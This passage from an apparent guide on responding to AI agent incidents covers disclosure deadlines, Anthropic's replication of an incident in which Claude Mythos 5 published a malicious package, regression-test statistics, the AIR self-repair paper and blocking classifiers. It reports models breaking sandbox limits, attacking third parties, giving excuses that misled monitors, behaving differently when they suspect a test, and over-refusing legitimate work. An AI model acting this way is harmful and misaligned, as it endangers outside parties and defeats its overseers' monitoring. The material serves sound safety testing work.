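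California's definition is narrower. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. None of the forms comes close to meeting this definition, and Google's case would qualify only if it involved an injury or this kind of deception. The Hugging Face intrusion is more arguable because some agents disguised their commands, but the examples METR found were small.

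New York's law, which is not yet in force, sets a shorter deadline, but it is also aimed at severe harm and so would probably not cover the forms either.

If a false tip did qualify, whether Anthropic gave notice in time would depend on which deadline applied. All the deadlines depend on when the company learns of the incident, so the 72 days before 28 September would not count. Anthropic's notice on 7 October would have met a 15-day limit, which would have run until 13 October, but missed New York's 72-hour limit, which would have ended on 1 October.

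These laws also require reports to government authorities, not to the person or office that received the false record, so a company could comply with all of them without telling the Philadelphia police.

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It told Anthropic to be open with the public as well as the affected organisations. The demand would cover every case in this section, but Curi and colleagues note that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement.

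The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to report incidents to the government. For now, each runbook needs its own deadline for telling recipients. A reasonable limit is one working day after staff confirm that a real organisation received the form, with a phone call the same day if someone might act on it.

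## Turning an incident into a test: Anthropic's replication of the package case

Correcting a false police tip or a duplicate refund repairs the damage but doesn't make the agent less likely to repeat the mistake. The last of the four jobs is to turn the incident into a regression test. Anthropic did this after Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and it reported how the tests were designed and how often its models failed them.

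Anthropic's earlier tests had given no warning. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

### Two ways to repeat the incident

One way is resampling, which Anthropic had already used with edited transcripts to find out why Mythos 5 went ahead. When a re-run took several steps, a Claude model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the outside world.

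Anthropic then gave nine models the unedited transcripts of three of its incidents and had each model take one turn. The table shows roughly how often three kinds of model declined to continue.

| Model | Publishing the package | Attacking neighbouring systems | Attacking a similarly named company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the original incident | 23% | Almost never | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Almost never | About half |
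| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Anthropic also applied the method to the UK AI Security Institute's case. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

The simulated replication starts from the beginning, with no saved history. Anthropic used an automated auditor, an AI model that sets up a scenario, simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A version of this tool, Petri, is public. The auditor gave each model a hacking exercise on a simulated internet that it could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a package with a backdoor, deceived a person, or broke into a third party's system.

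Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The other five models ranged from 12% to 39%.

The exercise differs from the incident in ways that affect what these figures mean. The original prompt set no limits on where Mythos 5 could look, but the replication does, so a model that breaks them is also disobeying an instruction. The 82% covers four kinds of harm, so it isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 would publish a package. The auditor's pressure probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed exercise. Anthropic doesn't know how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task, so nobody can convert the 31% into an expected number of incidents.

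The comparison between models is more useful. If Anthropic ran each model 150 times, the sampling error is about seven percentage points either way. The difference between 31% and 33% is therefore too small to separate those two models, but Mythos 5 is clearly worse than both.

Opus 5 never continued the package plan when resampled from the saved transcript, but it caused severe harm in almost a third of the simulated exercises. The resampling covered a single turn, while the simulation gave the model many chances to go wrong. A team that relied on resampling alone would have concluded that Opus 5 no longer had the fault.

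### Four tests from one incident

One saved incident can provide four tests, each of which runs a different part of the system.

| Test | Procedure | Passing result | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Send the saved proposal to the check, without running a model | The check refuses it | A missing or wrong rule, or one that somebody removed by accident |
| Monitor | Send the saved transcript to the monitor | An alert before the harmful action | A monitor that overlooks the behaviour or accepts the agent's excuse |
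| Model | Resample from just before the error | The model acts differently, at an agreed rate | A tendency in the model, which a new version or prompt can bring back |
| Whole system | Repeat the task against simulated outside systems | The forbidden effect stays below an agreed rate | A bad connection between parts that work separately |

For the toner agent, the saved proposal is the order for 40 boxes, which was below the original check's spending limit. Suppose the repaired check multiplies the quantity by the box size, compares the result with the 40 cartridges the employee requested, and rejects the order. After every software change, staff can confirm in a fraction of a second that the check still rejects it, whether a person or an agent wrote the rule. The check gives the same result for the same order every time, so one run per case is enough. But the test doesn't show whether the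 model still misreads quantities.

The monitor test is worth running with and without the agent's reasoning text. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Mythos 5's excuses would probably have kept one of Anthropic's offline monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, from flagging the package case, but that monitor flagged far more of the actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In the internal research model's case, the same monitor raised an alert only when the model mentioned the harm in its reasoning.

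The alert also has to come in time. The package was online for less than an hour, so a monitor that reviews transcripts overnight could flag it correctly but too late to contain it. Anthropic's real-time monitor avoids this delay by blocking the action before it runs.

Resampling takes the least computation of the ways to test the model's own behaviour. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in the original session and committed to the package plan at around the 67th. The research model went astray only after its target had shut down, 24 hours into the exercise. Repeating that whole session 300 times would take most of a year of computer time, whereas resampling needs one response per trial.

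Simulating the whole system requires the most resources of any of the tests, but it can reveal faults that the others miss. In Kodathala's experiment, for example, agents bypassed a working permission gateway by using tools that nobody had connected to the gateway. Simulation also shows what an agent does after a refusal. When Anthropic continued the package transcript from the point where a safety filter would have blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

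A mixed result helps locate the problem. If the permission check and the monitor pass but the whole system fails, staff should look for a route around them. If the model fails but the whole system passes, the barriers are containing a fault the model still has. The company may accept this, but then it has to repeat the whole-system test whenever it changes a barrier.

### Capturing the incident

Staff can build the tests in six steps:

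1. Remove personal data and live credentials from the transcript.
2. Replace every outside system with a simulator.
3. Define the forbidden effect as a check on the simulator's state.
4. Confirm that the old version fails.
5. Write variants.
6. Assign an owner.

Staff should replace names and keys with invented ones in the same format, because a page full of blacked-out words looks like a test. Even small edits can change a model's behaviour. The internal research model stopped 5.5% of the time. That rate fell to zero when Anthropic made the real company look fictitious, and rose to 14% when it started the model's reasoning with a neutral sentence. Before relying on an edited transcript, staff should therefore run it beside the original, in protected storage and with simulated tools, and compare the failure rates.

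A simulated package registry has to let the agent open an account, upload a package and see it listed. A simulated supplier has to accept orders, return order numbers and sometimes time out. Simulators written as ordinary code respond consistently but can't handle actions that nobody anticipated. A language model can improvise a response to anything, although Anthropic points out that model-written messages supposedly from people may reveal the simulation. It makes sense to use ordinary code for the system where the forbidden effect would appear and a language model for the rest.

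The simulation also needs whatever put pressure on the agent, such as a missing target or a broken command for giving up. It must not have a network connection or real keys, and staff should verify this before every run.

The check on state looks for a new package in the simulated registry in the package case, and counts the cartridges on order at the simulated supplier in the toner case. The agent's own statements are a poor substitute for these checks. Anthropic asked the research model 300 times whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real. In 225 answers the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually after narrowing its plan or arguing that the targets were simulated.

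A vague definition also makes results hard to compare. In one Anthropic experiment, Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment in about 45% of re-runs from the moment before it chose the package plan. In another, it failed to back off in about 77% of re-runs from the same point. The two experiments counted different things, and the first followed the model for five turns while the second followed it for one. Some harms, such as deceiving a person, leave no trace in a database, so a grader has to read the messages, and staff should check a sample of the grader's decisions.

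If the old version passes, the test lacks whatever caused the incident. Mythos 5's 82% shows that Anthropic's exercise does not have this problem. Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it did not have the OpenAI models that had carried out the real one. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. That alone could have meant that the exercise was too difficult or too obviously fake, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks where cheating earned rewards attacked in 38% of runs. The exercise can therefore detect the behaviour in at least one model that has it.

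Variants of a test show how far the fault extends. After testing whether models would try to leave a test environment during hacking tasks, Anthropic ran variants with ordinary software development, data work and system administration. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of the runs with these ordinary tasks, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. For the toner agent, variants might include envelopes sold in packs of 500, a supplier that lists prices per cartridge, and an employee who asks for "four boxes".

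The owner updates the simulators when a supplier changes its ordering system, and decides whether a failure is genuine. People are tempted to explain failures away. When automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks at Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anyone who dismisses a failed test should give a written reason, and someone whose project is not waiting for the release should confirm that reason.

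### How many runs a pass requires

A model that still fails 31% of the time, as Opus 5 did in the simulation, passes five runs in a row with probability

0.69⁵ ≈ 0.16

About one team in six that tested such a model five times would therefore declare it repaired.

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If it accepts only a clean result, the 3/n rule for clean searches gives about 300 runs. The exact calculation is:

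0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 299

The requirement of no failures at all is hard on good versions, though. A version that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299, and the company would then reject it. It can avoid most of these rejections by doing more runs and allowing a failure or two:

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
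|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

Staff have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 runs, see one failure and then continue to 473 to try to pass under the second rule, a version that fails 1% of the time has almost an 8% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass rises to about 40% if a team makes ten ineffective changes and runs the full test after each. A version that passes after several failures should have to pass again on fresh variants.

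The company should set the 1% limit by dividing the number of mistakes it can tolerate by the number of times the situation will arise. If the toner agent will place 600 orders a year for goods sold in boxes, and the company can accept six wrong proposals reaching the approval screen, the limit is 6/600, or 1%.

A 1% failure rate is far too high when the failure is publishing malicious software or deleting a customer's only database. Demonstrating a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs, so the company needs a permission check that refuses the action every time. It shouldn't assume that a model and a monitor together will be as reliable. If the model fails in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 5% of failures, the combined rate is 0.05% only if the two kinds of error are unrelated. In the package case, the reasoning that accompanied the model's harmful actions also misled the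 offline monitor.

It is usually better for staff to start with many variants and then add runs for the ones that matter most. If they run ten variants 30 times each without a failure, they can be confident that the average failure rate across the variants is below about 1%, although any one variant could still fail up to about 10% of the time. Running a single variant 300 times would give a precise estimate for that variant but no information about the others.

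Comparing two versions takes even more runs. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic saw slightly worse alignment scores for the version it eventually chose, but the difference was within the variation it had seen between training runs. A company needs about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 50 runs of each, it would usually find no clear difference.

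### Models that recognise the simulation

In every harmful run of Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to regard the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it thought the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

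This makes the failure rates harder to interpret. A model that recognizes a test as simulated and plays along may be harmless in real use. However, Mythos 5 wrongly gave the same justification when it was acting on the real internet. A model that accepts causing harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation will cause real harm when that belief is wrong, so these failures should still count against it.

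The opposite error is more dangerous, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

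Staff can at least measure the problem by recording which runs include a mention of a test by the model. If 300 runs are clean but the model voiced suspicion in 270 of them, only 30 show how it acts when it voices none, and the upper limit on its failure rate there is about 10%. That limit may be too low, since models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Resampling helps because the earlier tool results in the transcript came from real systems. The permission check avoids the problem entirely because its result doesn't depend on what the model believes.

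### Training to the test

A developer can also train a model on the exact exercise until it passes, without changing what the model does elsewhere. A company that rents its model can make the same mistake by adding "toner comes in boxes of ten" to the system prompt. The agent will then pass the toner test but may still order 500 times too many envelopes. Staff should keep some variants of the test secret from whoever trains the model or edits the prompt, and use them only to decide whether to release.

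Anthropic has some evidence that training can improve a model's reasoning even in scenarios it was not trained on. Halfway through training Mythos 5, Anthropic made a separate branch with more exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 on scenarios that were not part of the training. The average was 5.2 when the branches separated, 2.8 for the branch with the extra exercises and 4.1 for the released model. There were only 12 scenarios, but the result supports using such exercises.

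The low scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on biased reasoning are also fairly credible, because Anthropic had not been tracking the fault closely before it investigated the incidents. Future scores will deserve less trust, because once a developer uses a test to choose between versions, it begins to select models that pass it, even if it never trains on the test. The hacking exercise is now a standard part of Anthropic's pre-release tests, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* lists a section on publishing harmful content to public package registries in the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic's report on the new model.

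### Tests that are too narrow

Mythos 5 had by far the worst result in the copy of its own incident, yet it never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model, caused severe harm in 27% of the hacking exercises but tried to leave its environment in 70% of the ordinary software tasks, the highest rate of any model. A company that tested only one of these situations would have misjudged how the models behave in the others.

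Good results on an established test can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on destructive actions by an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that report, the model failed one such test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had also resampled transcripts from its coding tool. None of this testing covered an impossible hacking task with an open internet connection.

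Variants reduce this weakness, but people tend to write variants that resemble the incident they already know. Incidents at other companies and near misses from the company's own logs are useful supplements. Anthropic used OpenAI's and the UK institute's cases for its new exercises, and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers can work with it.

### Passing by refusing everything

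The easiest way to pass all these tests is to block the agent's work. For example, a gateway that refuses every order would also refuse the one for 40 boxes of toner. Anthropic's filters against misuse for hacking would have stopped its three main incidents, but the instructions for the exercise would have triggered them before the model did anything wrong. Anthropic doesn't use these filters in hacking tests because they would also interrupt legitimate runs.

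Models can have the same fault. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of severe harm in the hacking exercise, at 12%. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking-related requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more legitimate ones. This caution may partly explain the low rate of harm.

A similar worry affected the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted the exercises in accepting obstacles partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for any laziness. Separately measuring useful work with and without the exercises might have shown this before the release.

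Dehghantanha proposes several measures that a company can calculate from an agent's records, including an Unsafe Action Rate. An agent that does nothing would score perfectly on this measure, so the release threshold should also include the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Preventing unsafe actions need not conflict with completing legitimate tasks. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and described the safeguards as equally robust.

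Each forbidden case should therefore have a permitted counterpart that differs only in the detail that matters. In the package case, the counterpart could be a harmless package that the agent is allowed to publish in a company's own registry. The toner agent has to avoid ordering 40 boxes and still order the four that the Leeds office needs.

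## Automating the response: the AIR experiment and automatic stops

The PocketOS agent deleted a database in a single call that took nine seconds, while OpenAI's responders began stopping runs more than five hours after the alert of 19 July. Software can react much faster. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested how much of the response an agent can carry out itself. With AIR (Agent Incident Response), the agent checks for an incident after its tool calls, repairs the damage and writes a rule to prevent a recurrence, without waiting for a person. Anthropic instead chose to have a separate program stop the agent and then alert someone.

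### How AIR handles a copied file

AIR works from a set of rules, each with three parts. The "trigger" names the tool whose use activates the rule. The "check" describes in ordinary English what counts as an incident. The "remediate" part lists what the agent should do about it.

In the paper's main example, a user asks a coding agent to organise a project directory and write a report on the system's configuration. The agent decides to copy several system files into a temporary folder, including one that lists the machine's user accounts. The request is harmless, but a sensitive file is now in an unprotected place. The response goes as follows:

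1. The agent made the copy with its Python tool, which is the trigger for a rule about copied files, so AIR activates that rule.
2. AIR has the agent check whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected directory. The agent inspects the folder, the tool's result and the recent history.
3. The agent follows the remediate part. It deletes the copy and confirms that no other sensitive files remain exposed.
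4. AIR instructs the agent to end the original task.
5. The agent writes a new rule, based on its plan, the command it ran, the state of the folder and the check that caught it.

The new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user-level folders. It applies before a tool runs, so it can prevent the next incident, whereas the original rule can only clean up after one.

This new rule is both too broad and too narrow. It would block an agent from copying a harmless system file, even when a configuration report legitimately needs the copy. An agent that posted a sensitive file online without copying it first would not match the rule.

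### What the experiments measured

Xiao and colleagues tested three agents, all running GPT-5. The code agent writes and runs programs, the embodied agent acts in a simulated home, and the computer-use agent operates websites through a browser. The researchers provoked incidents with existing collections of risky tasks, such as putting a fork in a microwave. They wrote the AIR rules by hand for each category of risk, and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. They left out tasks that the model refused or could not complete.

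| | Code | Embodied | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Repaired | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Repeat prevented | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |

Published repair rates are rare, and *Always-On Agents* found none among the 435 works it examined. But AIR's perfect repair score for the code agent covers only 22% of that agent's incidents. Xiao and colleagues treated 18 of the 25 code categories as irreversible, including deleting sensitive files or posting them online, and measured only detection and prevention for these. That avoids giving credit for impossible repairs, but it means AIR offered no repair for most code incidents. The "irreversible" label is also rather loose, because it covers code with a badly chosen random seed, which a programmer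 could rewrite.

The detection rates apply to incidents that somebody had expected, because the researchers wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test collections. Nobody at Anthropic had written a rule about publishing packages before Mythos 5 published a package.

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks that closely resembled the risky ones, for example with a potato in place of the fork. It also raised none on 35 safe browser tasks, although the agent completed only eight of them. By the 3/n rule, a false alarm rate of about 3.5% is still compatible with these 85 results. Xiao and colleagues report no such test for the code agent. They also counted only tasks that AIR wrongly flagged as incidents, so the result is of little use for estimating how many legitimate plans the new rules would block.

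On average, the agents took 7 to 12 seconds to detect an incident and another 11 to 26 seconds to repair it. Writing the new rule took 36 to 94 seconds. The checks also slowed safe tasks, from 27 to 40 seconds in the simulated home and from 65 to 91 seconds in the browser. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a check only when the code contains a risky command, or having a small, fast model run the checks in parallel.

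GPT-5 can also write the rules. The researchers gave it three example rules, a description of the agent's tools and some sample tasks, and used its rules without correction. Detection fell from 96% to 85% for code, from 100% to 96% for the embodied agent and from 94% to 89% for computer use. Some rules were too specific, such as one that covered a metal fork but not other metal objects. Others were too vague, or required impossible repairs such as "restore deleted file". Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

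A further test removed AIR's remediate instructions, so the agent had to work out its own repair. Success fell from 92% to 81% for the embodied agent and from 98% to 77% for computer use, and repairs took about 30% longer. Much of AIR's success therefore comes from people deciding on the repair in advance, as they do in a runbook.

The researchers tested the new blocking rules by running the same tasks in three rounds, the first without them. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 code tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 embodied tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. The code agent needed only nine rules, so each rule must have covered several tasks. But the researchers mostly tested the rules on the tasks that had produced them, and every task was risky, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored at least as well.

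### The agent as its own responder

The AIR paper gives two reasons for this design. First, an agent can act before its next step adds to the damage. Second, whether an action is harmful often depends on the situation, and the agent already has the recent history and the tools to inspect and change its surroundings. These reasons are persuasive for the copied file, because a person might need several minutes just to read the transcript while the file stayed exposed.

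However, the agent's context also contains its own reasons for acting. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models, including GPT-5, rate actions for risk or correctness. The models tended to rate an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In a code-review test, the chance that a correct patch scored higher than a faulty one fell from 99% to 89% when the model rated its patch in the same response that produced it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

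AIR may suffer less from this bias because the agent has to judge only whether a described condition is true. Detection rates were high when GPT-5 checked its own actions, but the agents in those tests caused incidents by following risky instructions, so they had little to justify. Mythos 5's excuse that the internet was simulated misled one of Anthropic's offline monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given its reasoning and about 50% when not. An agent with the same excuse could pass AIR's check by deciding that the public registry was fake.

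Xiao and colleagues propose that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person, but this would not catch an agent that is confidently wrong. A better safeguard is to run the check in a new session that contains only the actions and their results. The same model can run this check, because Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling a model it had written something did not cause the bias.

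The agent also needs its tools and credentials to carry out the repair, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers agents with hidden malicious behaviour, recommends revoking credentials and blocking outgoing traffic first. An agent that made an honest mistake could perhaps keep its access for another 20 seconds, but nobody knows yet whether the mistake was honest. A separate program with permission to do only that repair avoids this problem.

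Deleting the copied file can also destroy evidence, such as timestamps that may show when it appeared and whether another program opened it. AIR's phishing rule is worse in this respect because it requires the agent to delete the fraudulent email, including the sender's address and links that security staff would use to find other recipients. Moving the file or email to a locked folder would end the exposure and keep the evidence. The repair program should also save the plan, command and folder state that AIR collects for its new rule, since these make up much of a proposal record.

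The simulated tasks included no suppliers, banks or police departments. AIR detected all 25 cases in which the code agent posted sensitive files online, but in a real case somebody would still have to ask the website to remove the file, find out who had downloaded it and replace any exposed keys. As tested, AIR does not alert anyone, so the agent's owner might not know that these steps were needed.

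An agent may also repair the effect it knows about and miss others. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 leading models disk snapshots and security alerts from ten compromised cloud servers. The models reliably found the problems the alerts pointed to but struggled to search for intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and planned repairs for all the problems on any one server.

### Stopping the call before it runs

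The classifier that Anthropic described on 31 August 2026 watches for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also built a version for training, modified so that the model would not learn to evade it.

The classifier reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's replayed incidents, but the company has not published its false-alarm or miss rates. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the closest figures, which are for a related classifier in Anthropic's coding tool. That classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier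 had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so nothing else the agent writes can affect its decision.

The coding classifier blocks an action but lets the agent try another way. It stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Ending the task at the first alarm would be impractical for ordinary work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless task with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. In a hacking test, ending the run at the first alarm makes sense because losing a run wastes only computing time.

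That choice matters most for a model like Mythos 5, which often tried a similar action after a refusal. In replays, the coding classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The research model rarely tried to continue its attack after a refusal, but because so few of its actions would have been denied, it could have done harm before the first refusal.

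| | AIR | Anthropic's blocking classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Detects an incident 7 to 12 seconds after the call and repairs it in another 11 to 26 | Blocks the call before it runs, then a person has to respond |
| False alarms | None in 85 safe tasks, which included no coding | No published rate, but 0.4% of actions for the related coding classifier |
| Evidence kept | The repair may delete or change it | The blocked call changes nothing, but ending the task may lose temporary files |
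| Effects already made | The agent repairs those that its rules cover | They remain until a person deals with them |

A company can block actions before they happen and also check them afterwards. Blocking is the only useful response to an action that nobody can reverse, such as posting a secret, but a later check can catch what the classifier missed. If Mythos 5 had already uploaded its package when the classifier first raised an alarm, ending the run would have prevented another upload but left the first package online.

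### What to leave to software

Software can safely block calls, end runs, revoke an agent's credentials and page a person without waiting for approval. A mistaken stop usually causes some delay, while waiting gives the agent time to do more. Some tasks need a safe stopping point. For example, a robot using a stove should turn it off before stopping. Software should also copy logs and other evidence automatically, since copying leaves the originals unchanged.

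Automatic repair is reasonable when the effect is inside the company's systems and a person has written and tested the exact repair beforehand. A program other than the agent should save a copy first and confirm the result afterwards. Moving the copied system file to a locked folder meets these conditions, but sending a second refund does not.

In other cases, software can prepare a repair for a person to approve. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so that the person approving an action can see how to undo it. New blocking rules can take effect at once as a temporary measure, but a person should review them within a day or so and test them on legitimate tasks. AI can also reconstruct events from logs, as it did for Hugging Face, if staff check the important findings.

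People still need to decide whether to contact outside organisations, move money, accept a loss, dismiss a serious alert or restart the agent. These decisions depend on legal duties and other people's interests, which none of these experiments tested.

A person asked to approve an action may still miss a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the coding classifier blocked it 89% of the time. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the tool, and people protecting their own projects might do better than the testers did. Even so, the result is a strong argument against having staff approve every routine call.

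Users of the tool reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read plans more carefully. A responder should therefore receive one complete repair plan with its evidence instead of 20 separate requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company can test its own reviewers as the study did, by occasionally giving them a plan with a deliberate mistake, such as a refund to a customer who has already received one. It should make sure that approving the plan cannot send the money.
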